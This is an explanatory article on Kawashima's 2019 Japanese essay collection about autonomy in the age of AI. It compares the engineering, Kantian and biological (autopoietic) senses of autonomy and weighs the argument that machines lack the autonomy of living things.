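# Shigeo Kawashima's 2019 collection on autonomy in the age of AI

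## What is the book, and why did it set out to rebuild the concept of autonomy?

Shigeo Kawashima's *AI時代の「自律性」* (*"Autonomy" in the Age of AI*), published by the academic press Keiso Shobo in October 2019, is a collection of essays in Japanese on what it means to call a person, an organism or a machine autonomous. Engineers use the word for machines that run for a while without step-by-step direction, philosophers for people who govern themselves by reasons they accept, and some biologists for anything alive. In its summary, the publisher calls autonomy a concept that influences the direction of society. The book's stated aim is to organize the existing scholarship to give people discussing artificial intelligence (AI) some common ground.

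### The volume and its authors

The book is short, with 209 pages plus nine of back matter. Kawashima, then an associate professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, edited it and wrote the introduction, "Why must we question autonomy now?" The National Diet Library's catalogue then lists two chapters. Yohei Nishida's is on the autonomy of life and the autonomy of machines, and Daisuke Harashima's is titled, roughly, "The self-formation of lived meaning and value, and the contingency of autonomy". The list ends in an ellipsis, so it does not show who else contributed.

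Nishida works in informatics and in library and information science. Tokai University's profile, *西田 洋平*, lists a paper on how theories of self-producing systems relate to biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. Harashima, who is at Waseda University's Future Robotics Organization, writes about technology from a humanities perspective. According to *Harashima Daisuke*, a profile from the arts centre Civic Creative Base Tokyo (CCBT), he focuses on how living beings differ from machines. He also translated the philosopher Yuk Hui's *Recursivity and Contingency* into Japanese, which may explain the "contingency" in his chapter title.

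Kawashima works in media studies and information ethics, and the collection is one of several of his works on how humans differ from machines. Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, used a theory of living systems to classify the AI of the time. In 2019 he also published two books for general readers. *AI倫理* (AI Ethics), written with the information scholar Toru Nishigaki, criticises the idea that computers will far outstrip human minds. *AI×クリエイティビティ* (AI × Creativity), written with Yutaka Kubota, is about automatic creation and what remains particular to people. Kawashima's *生成AI社会* (2024), on generative AI, also has a chapter on the essential difference between humans and machines.

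All three authors listed in the catalogue draw on the same body of theory, so the book is probably one school's argument about how everyone else uses the word "autonomy" rather than a neutral survey.

The fullest account of why the book exists is *人工知能・ロボット・サイボーグの倫理的問題に関する理論的かつ実証的研究* (Kawashima, 2020), the editor's report on a three-year grant for research into the ethics of AI, robots and cyborgs. The project combined theory with an analysis of newspaper coverage and two national postal surveys. The theoretical work started from the line between living things and machines. Partway through, Kawashima concluded that he first needed to address the many senses of "autonomy", which nobody had put into a system. He held several study meetings on the problem, and these led to the book.

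It makes sense to define "autonomous" first because its meaning can affect whom we blame. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, someone who thinks of an autonomous vehicle as being like an autonomous person may look for fault in the car. Someone who takes "autonomous" to mean only that nobody was steering will look to the people who built and deployed it. The two could argue for a long time before noticing that they are using the word differently.

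Kawashima says the book asks two questions. The first is how human autonomy differs from machine autonomy. The second, which seems harder, is how to understand heteronomy (being governed by outside rules or purposes) in human beings. People obey their managers, stop at red lights and buy what a website recommends. If following outside rules disqualifies a machine from being autonomous, why doesn't it disqualify most people for much of the day?

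### Japan's third AI boom

The book appeared during what Japanese writers call the third AI boom, which Kawashima dates from 2014. *求められる先端技術の倫理* (2021), the introduction to his later book on the ethics of future technologies, describes some of the developments people were reacting to. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. IBM's Watson had moved from a television quiz to call centres and medical diagnosis, companies were testing driverless cars, and sociable robots such as Pepper and the seal-shaped Paro were appearing in ordinary settings.

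Deep learning was behind much of this. It lets a program work out for itself which features of an image or a sound to use, whereas engineers had often specified them by hand. The phrase "for itself" describes the engineering advance fairly, but it also sounds like it describes a mind, which is roughly how the confusion over autonomy starts.

The government took an interest in robots before AI. In 2015 a government council issued a New Robot Strategy on the premise that Japan, long first in the world in industrial robots, now had to build small general-purpose ones. The communications ministry circulated draft guidelines for AI research and development in 2017, and in March 2019 the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Kawashima was evidently following these policy discussions, since he published an article that same year on the place of the "human-centred" in an AI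 society. The newspapers he analysed had long mentioned robots more often than AI, but by the end of the decade they mentioned AI more often.

Yokota (2019), in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, noted that books on AI and the law came out one after another in Japan between 2016 and 2018. Yamamoto, in *Book Review Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, described people expecting AI to improve efficiency and productivity while fearing unemployment and a surveillance society.

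From October 2017 to March 2021, one public research programme, run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, funded two projects with "autonomy" or "autonomous" in their titles. Asada's *自律性の検討に基づくなじみ社会における人工知能の法的電子人格* reported on a project that examined autonomy in connection with electronic personhood, a separate legal status for an AI system. Matsuura's *自律機械と市民をつなぐ責任概念の策定* reported on an attempt to frame a concept of responsibility linking "autonomous machines" with citizens. Judging by the titles alone, Asada's project investigated the autonomy of AI, while Matsuura's used "autonomous" as an ordinary label for a kind of machine.

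*自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, agency, trust"), a talk by a legal philosopher at Keio University (Oya, 2018), shows how hard autonomy is to define. It began with Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels who keeps rescuing his employer, Bertie Wooster, from trouble. Jeeves has far better judgement than Wooster, yet his job is to serve him. An engineer would probably call Jeeves autonomous because he needs no instructions, but a lawyer would want to know on whose behalf he was acting.

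The catalogue lists four parts in Kawashima's introduction to the 2019 volume: an opening, "Various autonomies", "Neocybernetics as a bridgehead", and an outline of the book. Neocybernetics is a family of theories about systems that produce themselves and about the observers who describe them. In the project report, Kawashima also uses "bridgehead", a military term for a foothold that lets the rest of an army cross a river, to describe the distinction between living things and machines. The headings and the report suggest a plan to survey the senses of autonomy and then judge them all from the biological one. A philosopher in Kant's tradition would start from the person and a roboticist from the task, and each would order the senses differently.

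### Cells and car factories

The theory is based on a contrast between two kinds of production. One is autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", in which a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going. In *Autopoiesis and the Complexity of Life*, an introductory handout, Clarke traces the term to 1972 and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

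The usual example is a cell. Chemical reactions inside a bacterium build proteins and fats. Some of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up those same reactions. The fats form a membrane that stops the enzymes and raw materials from drifting apart. If the membrane bursts, the reactions soon fail, and if the reactions fail, nothing repairs the membrane. The cell takes in food from outside, but the cell itself uses that food to build more of itself.

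Allopoiesis is the production of something other than oneself, for a purpose set from outside. A car factory, for example, turns steel and parts into cars. The cars do not become part of the factory or help maintain it. Technicians repair its presses and replace its worn-out robots, using parts that other firms make. The company that owns the factory decides what it produces and can refit it to make vans.

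This definition covers both what a system produces and what purpose it serves, which are separate questions. A factory that made all its own spare parts would be closer to self-production, but it would still be working for the car company. Kawashima's 2016 paper stresses purpose, and classes the AI of the third boom as allopoietic machines, which must produce outputs in line with goals that humans have set.

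In *A study of the differences of sensitivity and creativity*, a project that began in 2020, Oi and Kawashima describe both kinds of producing as creativity. Every living thing creates itself, which they call radical creativity. Human beings can also create other things, as machines do, a combination they call double creativity. On this view, a novelist and a text generator may both produce stories, but only the novelist is also keeping herself alive.

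### From cybernetics to fundamental informatics

The older cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in the 1940s, deliberately treated animals and machines alike. It studied control by feedback, as when a thermostat or a warm-blooded body corrects departures from a certain temperature. *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* (2021), a chapter of Kawashima's later book, traces the effects of this thinking. In the mid-twentieth century, an ancient wish to build mechanical minds combined with the idea of information, and it became common to put humans and machines on a single spectrum.

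Like cybernetics, neocybernetics studies systems, but it also examines who is observing them and whether each system makes itself. In his 2021 introduction, Kawashima names the physicist Heinz von Foerster as its originator. Maturana and Varela supplied the theory of autopoiesis. Nishigaki, Kawashima's co-author on *AI倫理*, developed fundamental informatics, a Japanese branch of neocybernetics.

If the single spectrum came from a way of thinking about information, then the concept of information needs reworking, which Nishigaki set out to do. In *基礎情報学の射程*, he describes asking graduate students in information studies what information is and how to measure it, and getting muddled answers. He also asks whether it is a contradiction for someone to finish a thick book and complain that it contained little information.

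Under the standard engineering measure, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. The result of a fair coin toss therefore carries one bit whether it decides a bet or a war, and a thick book carries a great many bits. A disappointed reader who says the book contained little information means that little in it mattered to her. Fundamental informatics treats this second sense as the basic one, in which information begins as meaning for a living thing and signals in machines come later.

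The theory accordingly distinguishes life information, social information and machine information. Taniguchi and Inoue (2023) list these three kinds in *ロボットと人との共存*, the afterword to another Keiso Shobo volume. Smoke is life information for an animal that smells it and runs. A shout of "fire" is social information because it depends on a language people share. A phone recording of the shout is machine information, a string of digits that the phone can copy without anything being at stake for it.

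Fundamental informatics also offers a way to approach Kawashima's question about human heteronomy. It treats minds and organisations as a Hierarchical Autonomous Communication System, in which smaller systems sit inside larger ones and what an observer sees depends on the level. For example, a call-centre worker reading from a script turns queries into approved answers at the company's level, much as a chatbot would, but at the level of her own mind she is still producing thoughts that no one else can produce for her.

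Kawashima used a similar shift of viewpoint in a 2018 book chapter on information ethics, and it fits one of the main findings of his project report. He concluded that humans and machines differ in essence but appear to blend together at the level of society, and that the resulting arrangement constrains what individuals do. These are Kawashima's own conclusions from before and after the 2019 collection, and his co-authors may not share them in every detail.

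### After publication

No review of the volume turned up, though a Japanese journal may well have published one. Its contributors have continued to work together. Kawashima and Harashima contributed to Takahashi, Harashima and colleagues' *責任ある人工知能ロボット* (2026), on the ethical, legal and social aspects of responsible AI robots. Nishida and Harashima wrote for the 2023 volume, which brought together fundamental informatics and the work of the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi.

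Taniguchi came across Nishigaki's book in the Kyoto University shop as a doctoral student. He found its framework surprisingly close to his own theory of how symbols emerge through communication, and later regretted that the two lines of research had so little to do with each other. Nishida's chapter in the 2023 volume was the first to compare in detail how the two theories describe a system. The authors spent more than a year in discussion but, Taniguchi and Inoue report, argued repeatedly over how to interpret "system" and "embodiment" and had reached no final agreement when the book went to press.

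## What do engineers, philosophers and biologists each mean by autonomy?

In the German handbook entry *Autonomie*, Gottschalk-Mazouz divides autonomy into independence, self-reliance and self-determination. People discussing technology mostly mean independence and self-reliance, while people discussing human beings mostly mean self-reliance and self-determination. Biologists use the word in a third way, for anything alive. Calling these three uses functional, personal and biological autonomy helps keep them distinct.

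### Functional autonomy

A machine has functional autonomy when it performs a task for some time without step-by-step human direction. The basic test is how long it keeps doing the task without a person present.

Engineers add different conditions to this, and Casanovas and Noriega (2026) collect several of them in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*. The roboticist George Bekey requires a machine to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, stress that an autonomous agent learns to make up for gaps and mistakes in its initial knowledge. In 2016, the US Defense Science Board called systems that follow fixed rules merely automated, and kept "autonomous" for systems that can put together and choose between courses of action. A robot lawnmower that repeats the same pattern all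 summer would meet Bekey's condition but not the others.

Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini also distinguish being able to do a task alone from being allowed to do it alone. A test car whose safety driver never touches the wheel may be able to drive itself, but it is not yet allowed to do so unsupervised.

Functional autonomy comes in degrees. The best-known scale is for cars and comes from SAE, an American engineering association. Takahashi summarises its six levels in *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*. At level 0 a person does all the driving. Level 1 adds driver assistance and level 2 adds partial automation, but the person is still the driver. At level 3 the system drives in certain settings, such as motorways, and a person must step in when necessary. At level 4 the system does all the driving under specified conditions, as in a driverless taxi that works only in certain districts.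 At level 5 it does all the driving everywhere, and the passenger only names a destination. SAE calls these "levels of driving automation" and discourages the word "autonomous", partly because the cars do not govern themselves.

Takahashi proposes a similar scale for AI that does scientific research, running from 0 to 6. Each step up removes something that a person has to supply:

- **Level 0:** People supply the whole program, as when the early computer ENIAC calculated the paths of shells in 1946.
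- **Level 1:** People supply a set of possible answers and a way to score them, and the machine searches, as in the board game Go.
- **Level 2:** The machine has to run real experiments to get the scores. A robot system at Liverpool ran 700 in seven days in search of a better photocatalyst.
- **Level 3:** The machine also proposes hypotheses, in a format that people have fixed.
- **Level 4:** The machine can change the format, for instance by positing something nobody has observed, as astronomers did when they explained the odd orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet.
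- **Level 5:** People supply only the aim of the research.
- **Level 6:** People supply nothing, and the machine sets its own aims.

This scale does not measure ability. A Go program that beats the world champion is only level 1, while an artificial cell that developed crude symbols for its surroundings in order to survive could count as level 6. Takahashi also notes that "autonomy" doesn't specify whether a goal comes from outside or inside the system, and uses "spontaneity" for the capacity to set new goals. A machine can therefore have a great deal of functional autonomy while serving only other people's purposes.

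### Personal autonomy

Philosophers care about whose purposes an agent pursues. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy is self-legislation, meaning that the will gives itself the law it acts on. This differs from doing whatever one likes, because you must be able to will the principle behind your action as a law for everyone.

If a taxi driver always gives the correct change only because she is afraid of losing her licence, Kant would call that heteronomy, because she follows the rule for the sake of something else she wants. She is acting autonomously if she does it because she could not will that everybody cheat whenever it benefited them. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether she is autonomous just by watching her, whereas an engineer might judge a machine's autonomy that way.

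Most modern accounts set aside the universal law and focus on how people relate to their own motives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons have desires about their desires. Our driver may crave a cigarette and also wish that she did not. If she smokes anyway, she acts on a desire that she disowns. Gerald Dworkin, whom Casanovas and Noriega quote, similarly holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that move her. On this view, she might gamble away her wages autonomously, as long as she endorses her wish to gamble on reflection.

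But someone else may have planted the endorsement. A driver brought up to love obedience might reflect on her obedience and approve of it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a stricter account, which Battaglia (2026) adopts in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*. A responsible person must make decisions in a way that responds to reasons, and she must have made that way of deciding her own, which involves understanding how her actions come about and accepting responsibility for them. Other philosophers put more weight on circumstances. Marina Oshana, for example, would say that a driver with no meaningful alternatives lacks autonomy, however sincerely she endorses her motives.

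Philosophers have not settled on one meaning either. In a review of Suzy Killmister's *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, Mitchell-Yellin reports that the word's uses are so hard to reconcile that some have called for a moratorium on it. Dworkin thought the uses had almost nothing in common except that autonomy belongs to persons and is desirable. If philosophers use the word this way, it excludes driverless cars by definition, because they are not persons.

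### Biological autonomy

The account of biological autonomy closest to Kawashima's school comes from Francisco Varela, one of the two biologists who developed the theory of autopoiesis. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he defined autonomous systems by their organisational closure. The processes in such a system form a network in which each depends on others to continue, and together they maintain the system as a distinct unit.

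"Closure" here means that a system's processes depend on one another in a loop. The system can still exchange material with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it takes in sugar and expels waste, and the bacterium would die in a sealed box. One way to test for closure is to stop a process, see whether the others eventually fail, and check whether the stopped process had itself depended on them. Autopoiesis is the case in which the network makes its own physical components. Varela's idea of autonomy was broader, and he applied it to the nervous and immune systems too.

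This kind of system also gives rise to norms. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its processes would stop without food, and nobody had to set that standard. Von Goldammer and Paul (2002), in *Autonomie in Biologie und Technik*, combine the closure of the organism with the point that a living thing is part of the world it observes. This helps explain why neocybernetics covers both self-production and observation.

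In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is roughly "heart" or "mind"), Toru Nishigaki, the founder of fundamental informatics, bases the biological sense of autonomy on the idea that all organisms follow rules that they determine self-referentially. Outsiders therefore cannot, even in principle, predict their behaviour accurately. In his view, machines act only as people direct or program them, and a complex and opaque AI is at most "pseudo-autonomous". The origin of the rules seems to me the stronger part of this definition, since nobody can accurately predict a non-living system like the weather a month ahead either.

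Biological autonomy leaves out reasons and morality altogether. A bacterium has it just as a judge does.

### A taxi, a bacterium and a driver

| | Functional autonomy | Personal autonomy | Biological autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes, in its service area: it drives with nobody steering | No: it has no motives that it could endorse or disown | No: factories and mechanics make and repair its parts |
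| Bacterium | Only loosely: it finds food undirected, but nobody gave it a task | No: it cannot reflect on why it swims towards sugar | Yes: its processes sustain one another and the cell |
| Human driver | Yes: she gets passengers across town without step-by-step direction | Usually: she can reflect on her motives and stand behind them | Yes: her body maintains itself |

The driver's entries can change during a single shift. If a robber holds a knife to her and orders her to the docks, she still drives skilfully and her body still maintains itself, but she is acting on a motive that she would reject if she could. If she falls asleep in a lay-by, she stops driving but her body continues to maintain itself.

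The fourth chapter of Kawashima's 2021 book describes human beings as both autonomous and heteronomous, depending on whether the observer takes the viewpoint of the individual or of society. A dispatcher chooses a taxi driver's passengers and the law sets her speed, so she looks heteronomous at the level of the firm, but she looks autonomous at the level of her own mind. The same is true of a call-centre worker who follows a script. Unlike Kant's contrast between autonomy and heteronomy, this one depends on the observer's viewpoint rather than on why the person obeys.

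### When an argument changes senses halfway

An argument about autonomy can go wrong by switching between the functional and personal senses of the word. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, and someone argues that the car must answer for the crash because it is autonomous and autonomous beings answer for their acts. Both premises sound true only because the first uses "autonomous" in the functional sense and the second uses it in the personal sense.

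The mistake is easy to see if "autonomy" has the same meaning in both premises. With functional autonomy, the second premise says that anything that works without step-by-step direction is responsible for what it does, so a robot lawnmower would be responsible for ruining a flower bed. With personal autonomy, the first premise is false, because the taxi does not govern itself by reasons that it accepts. With biological autonomy, both premises are false, because the taxi does not produce itself, and we don't hold bacteria, which do, responsible for the pneumonia they cause.

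Battaglia makes the same point about weapons. Using the word "autonomy" both for a condition of moral agency and for what a system can do hides the difference between them. Battaglia then argues that machines cannot have the first kind of autonomy, because responsibility belongs to a practice in which people demand reasons from one another, give them, and recognise each other's right to ask. This claim needs its own defence. It is easy to accept for a self-driving taxi, but a language model can give reasons when challenged and revise its answer, so the argument has to rest on whether the model understands or owns those reasons.

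Nishigaki reasons that because machines lack biological autonomy, it is impracticable to treat them as having free will or to hold them accountable. But bacteria have biological autonomy and are not accountable, so being alive is not enough for responsibility. It might still be necessary, but showing this would take a separate argument linking self-production to the ability to act on reasons.

### How Kawashima's school divides the word

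In the National Diet Library's catalogue entry for the 2019 volume, the title of Nishida's chapter pairs the autonomy of life with the autonomy of machines, which implies at least a biological sense and a machine sense. The headings do not show where the book places Kant, or whether it treats personal autonomy as a separate sense or as something that grows out of life.

Kawashima's 2021 chapter on humans and machines is more explicit, with a table comparing the two on seven points. Both get a circle, meaning yes, for logical inference, keeping a steady state, self-copying, learning and the working of neurons. For example, a refrigerator keeps a steady temperature and a spam filter learns. Both get a triangle for autonomy, because Kawashima thinks both have it but in different senses. Their marks differ only for autopoiesis, where humans get a circle and machines get a cross.

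Kawashima sensibly lets engineers keep the word "autonomous" and uses a more precise term, autopoiesis, to distinguish humans from machines. But that term applies to bacteria as well as people, so anyone interested in responsibility still needs an account of personal autonomy.

### One scale, many relations

Casanovas and Noriega, in a chapter of the 2026 volume *Regulating Autonomy*, report the same ambiguity but respond to it differently. They say that moral and legal autonomy differ in scope from artificial autonomy, though the two have many links. They doubt that a dictionary-style definition will help, and explain the word through a network of related concepts such as delegation, agency, harm and liability. For a driverless taxi, a lawyer would then ask who delegated the driving and within what limits. This helps in a dispute but leaves open whether the car and a human driver have any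 property in common.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, puts the engineering and philosophical senses on one spectrum. A weakly autonomous system chooses the means to goals that others set, while a strongly autonomous one also sets and revises its own goals and values. Yamada places Kant's self-legislation at the strong end. To build a strongly autonomous system, a designer starts with perception, memory, description and movement, adds a function that weighs information and selects actions, and then adds one that can rebuild all the others.

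Kant's idea of autonomy doesn't fit neatly at the far end of this scale, because a machine that rewrote its goals at random would set its own goals without binding itself to a law that it could will for everyone. Yamada and Battaglia both appeal to a "second-person" perspective but reach opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about whether behaving like a participant is enough to be one. Yamada takes the perspective to mean that we can recognise something as another agent from its behaviour, without settling whether it is conscious, while Battaglia takes it to mean that agents must be able to hold each other to account, which no machine can do.

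Joanna Bryson's 2026 lecture *The Limits of Artificial Agency* compares how several fields use the word "autonomy". In Bryson's early work on agent design, a program was autonomous because its plans set its priorities. In international relations, a country is autonomous to the degree that it runs its own internal affairs, and no country is fully autonomous. Bryson accepts that autonomy is a continuum but calls the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth", and describes chatbots as "by no means autonomous". Companies build chatbots from human culture, design restrictions for them and serve them to huge numbers of users. Bryson holds that moral agents assign responsibility to one another as peers, and that robots are not peers.

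Bryson also reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot's workings more transparent helped people understand it and made it seem less autonomous. These preliminary results suggest that some of the autonomy people see in machines comes from not knowing how the machines work.

Thomas Christian Bächle is more sceptical of the whole exercise. His essay *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, calls the either-or between human and machine autonomy "largely useless". If autonomy means taking care of oneself and being free from outside control, no machine has it fully, and neither does any human, since people depend on bodies, language, laws and tools. Bächle would treat autonomy as a quality of the relations between people and machines, and study how those relations change.

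Bächle is right that arguing over who should be called autonomous is unproductive. The point about dependence counts against any definition that requires complete independence, but much less against the others. Varela's bacterium gets all its sugar from its surroundings, but its processes still sustain one another. Although Dworkin's driver learned her values from other people, she can still reflect on them and make them her own.

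## Why does the book's approach deny machines the autonomy of living things, and does the argument hold?

The title of Yohei Nishida's chapter in the 2019 volume sets the autonomy of life beside the autonomy of machines. His colleagues explain in other works why they think the two differ in kind. Kawashima's 2016 article has the short version: AI systems do not produce themselves, and people decide what they are for. Harashima (2024), in *Life-in-formation*, gives a longer version and cites his own chapter in the 2019 volume for part of it. The essay appeared in Hui's collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024). Together they suggest an argument in four steps:

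1. Living things produce and maintain themselves.
2. Because a living thing has to keep itself going, some things are good or bad for it. Its purposes, and what things mean to it, arise from this activity.
3. People build AI systems, which produce outputs for purposes that people set.
4. AI systems therefore lack biological autonomy, however well they perform.

If biological autonomy just means self-production, machines lack it almost by definition. A program could beat every living person at chess without producing its own hardware. But Kawashima and Harashima also claim that meaning begins with living things, so nothing means anything to a machine. For that they need another premise, that only self-producing systems can have purposes of their own. Bacteria may get their purposes by producing themselves, but that doesn't rule out other ways of getting them.

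The argument also depends on which feature of machines is supposed to exclude them. Drug companies grow bacteria that engineers have altered to make insulin. People designed part of these bacteria and decide what they are for, but the bacteria still build their own membranes. Having a designer and serving someone else's purpose don't rule out biological autonomy, so the argument has to rest on whether a system makes its own parts.

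### What humans and machines share

The table below gives the seven-point comparison from Kawashima's *未来技術の倫理* (Ethics of Future Technologies), with examples from the same chapter.

| | Humans | Machines | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | Yes | Yes | Computers do it by transforming patterns of 0s and 1s |
| Homeostasis | Yes | Yes | A body stays near 36°C in hot or cold weather; an air conditioner steadies a room |
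| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Dividing cells copy their DNA; computers back up data |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Pupils remember a teacher's answers; spam filters learn from labelled examples |
| Neuron-like processing | Yes | Yes | Artificial neurons weigh their inputs and produce an output |
| Autonomy | Partial | Partial | Both have it, but in different senses |
| Autopoiesis | Yes | No | No machine has it so far |

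Some pioneers of computing treated one of the traits that machines share with living things as a sign of life or mind. W. Ross Ashby, an early cyberneticist, built a four-box device that returned to equilibrium when disturbed. He described it as alive and called its way of correcting errors "thinking". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat could have beliefs. Kawashima points out that by Ashby's standard a refrigerator is alive and thinks, and that if learning is what makes us human, a spam filter is human too.

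Self-replication is the trait most easily confused with self-production. A computer can copy all its data to a second disk, but a factory made both disks, and the copying doesn't build or repair them. A dividing cell, by contrast, also makes the material for the new cells.

The table fits a history of systems theory by Hideo Kawamoto, the philosopher who translated Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis into Japanese. As Hashimoto (2011) explains in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, Kawamoto distinguishes three generations. The first concerns systems that keep a steady state, the second concerns self-organisation, as when crystals form in a beaker, and the third concerns autopoiesis. Nishigaki added that a living thing needs all three but that only autopoiesis is enough to make something alive.

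### Why machines can look autonomous

AI systems sometimes surprise the people who made them, which can seem like a sign of a will. Harashima notes that some people similarly enjoy malfunctioning machines because a machine seems to show something like a life force when it departs from its rules.

He thinks this confuses two kinds of unpredictability. A machine operates in a way that people gave it, so if we can't predict it, the limitation is ours. A living thing produces its own way of responding. An animal's habits, for example, formed from what has kept it alive, and nobody specified them beforehand.

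Nishigaki makes a similar distinction in his 2018 book *AI原論*. In Yamamoto's account, a living thing changes its own operating rules as it adapts, and it also changes the way it changes them. Nobody outside can observe this second kind of change. An AI's rules may be too complicated for anyone to follow in practice, but someone could follow them in principle.

On this view, randomness doesn't make a machine autonomous either. A program that picks lottery numbers is unpredictable, but somebody fixed the range of possible numbers in advance. Harashima contrasts this kind of probability with contingency, in which something can happen that was not among any predefined possibilities. He cites his 2019 chapter for the claim that only systems that produce their own way of operating are open to contingency.

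Harashima uses two modes of observation to tell the two kinds of unpredictability apart. In "material" observation, someone outside a system records what goes in, what happens inside and what comes out. In "in-formational" observation, the observer takes the perspective of the system's own activity. Harashima compares this to drawing a circle. The finished circle has an inside and an outside, but the act of drawing it has neither. He says an organism is open materially, since it takes in food, but closed informationally, since nothing outside it dictates how it responds. A machine is open in both respects.

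It is hard to see how the second mode could settle a disagreement. People can observe their own experience from within, but not a bacterium's. Harashima warns that watching another observer from outside is still ordinary observation. So anyone who grants a bacterium a perspective but denies one to a language model must have another reason for treating them differently. The best reason is probably that the bacterium's processes sustain one another, which a biologist can check from outside.

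Neocyberneticists also disagree about how much should depend on the observer. According to Hashimoto, Kawamoto leaves the observer out, because an autopoietic system draws its own boundary by operating. Maturana and Nishigaki put the observer at the centre, and for Nishigaki this observer is always a human being, who chooses which level to describe.

Kawashima's chapter on social systems shows why the level of observation matters. When a convenience store replaces a cashier with another person or a machine, the payments continue. At the level of the economy, the person and the machine are both allopoietic, because each only supplies material for the next transaction. Only an observer who looks at the cashier instead of the payments will notice that the person is alive and the machine is not.

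But if so much depends on the observer, the line between life and machines may too. Hashimoto replies that observers cannot construct whatever they like. Their descriptions have to keep working in experience, and von Foerster added that reality should be consistent for at least two observers. That is a weak safeguard here, because many people could agree that their chatbot cares about them. Kawashima's 2016 article warns that people often personify things that are not alive, especially things modelled on living creatures. Kawamoto's version seems safer, since whether a cell's membrane holds doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

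### If the behaviour is the same

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. One such view, which John Searle called "strong AI", is that a computer with the right program literally is a mind (Morioka 2019, *人工知能と現代哲学*). Searle coined the term to attack the view. A functionalist could ask why it matters that a machine doesn't build its own parts if it behaves exactly like a system that does.

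Kawashima connects this view with cybernetics, which placed humans and machines on a single spectrum. Wiener saw no absolute difference in theory between sending a telegram and sending a human being. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined minds travelling between planets by laser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which peak at about 200 hertz, with processors, which run at about 2 gigahertz.

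Kawashima expects predictions of superintelligence to keep returning as long as people place brains and computers on the same scale. This may explain the predictions' appeal, but it does not show that they are false. The argument from self-production does not limit how well a machine can perform, so a system could surpass people at every task and still depend on them for all its spare parts.

Functionalists can accept that AI lacks biological autonomy, since they can hold that a computer made in a factory has a mind. They disagree with Kawashima's school about meaning. Harashima points out that a person who can't read Japanese can still copy Japanese characters accurately, and a reader of Japanese can then understand them. He thinks AI generates text on the same principle, by manipulating symbols that people have separated from their meaning.

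This comparison is weaker than it looks because language models can summarise the text, answer questions about it and spot a mistake in its reasoning, while the copyist can't do any of these. Harashima needs another argument to show that the models understand nothing.

A better reply is that nothing is at stake for the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, and a hungry bacterium swims towards sugar. A functionalist could say that each has an internal state that steers it towards what it needs. But the bacterium eventually falls apart without sugar, so the sugar matters to it. If the vacuum cleaner runs flat, it can sit for a month and work perfectly once its owner charges it, so the charge matters to the owner and not to the machine.

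That is a real difference, but it does not prove that things can matter only to systems that must keep themselves going. People care about many things that do nothing to keep them alive, such as whether a theorem is true or what happens to a forest after their death. Kawashima's school can say that this caring grew out of life, but it would still need to show that caring could not arise any other way.

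### Machines that maintain themselves

Another objection is that machines might start to produce themselves. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, largely agrees with Kawashima about current systems. Organisms work first to maintain themselves, while digital agents pursue goals that others assign them. But Hossaini does not expect this difference to be permanent. Evolution produced agency in bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced intelligence, so a machine might not need much intelligence to acquire agency either.

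Engineers are already working on robots that fuel themselves and on neural networks with bodies. In 1998, researchers reported that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its limited vision and movement helped by simplifying the problem. Hossaini thinks if a machine like this could make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great harm without being clever.

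Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reply that any agency machines appear to have comes from the people who created them. This is a plausible account of a robot that follows its designers' instructions. It would be less convincing if robots had been finding their own materials and building their successors for centuries, because the original engineers' work would account for how the robots began but not for how they kept going.

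Software models of self-production date back to at least 1974, when the engineer Ricardo Uribe developed Proto-Bio, a moving computer display of autopoiesis, as part of Maturana and Varela's research (Maulén de los Reyes, *Why Did Cybernetics Disappear from Latin America?*). Such a display can illustrate the theory, but the computer running it still depends on a chip factory and a power station. Even Mikkilineni (2022), who proposed *A New Class of Autopoietic and Cognitive Machines*, conceded that the AI of the time fell short of the basic self-production found in primitive organisms.

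In a note to the table, Kawashima writes that no examples exist of machines with autopoiesis. This is a claim about what people have built so far, so he could change the entry if someone built a robot that made and replaced all its own parts. Harashima's wording is stricter. He says that machines are allopoietic as long as they have external designers who produced them, which might exclude even that robot for ever because of its origin. The example of the insulin bacteria suggests that this condition is too strict.

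So the argument holds for present AI, but it does not show that no machine could ever have biological autonomy. It would also be easy to credit a machine with that autonomy too early. Hossaini at one point equates seeking energy from the environment with autocatalysis, in which a system produces the compounds its metabolism needs. The two are different, since a solar-powered lawnmower gets energy from its surroundings but makes none of its own parts.

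### Robots that form their own symbols

Tadahiro Taniguchi's robotics poses a subtler problem because it shares many of the school's sources, including autopoiesis theory. As a graduate student in the early 2000s, Taniguchi worked on the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a computer could come to mean anything. In Taniguchi and Inoue's afterword, he recalls deciding that the problem was badly posed, because symbols had to emerge from interaction and engineers should not expect to attach meanings to them afterwards.

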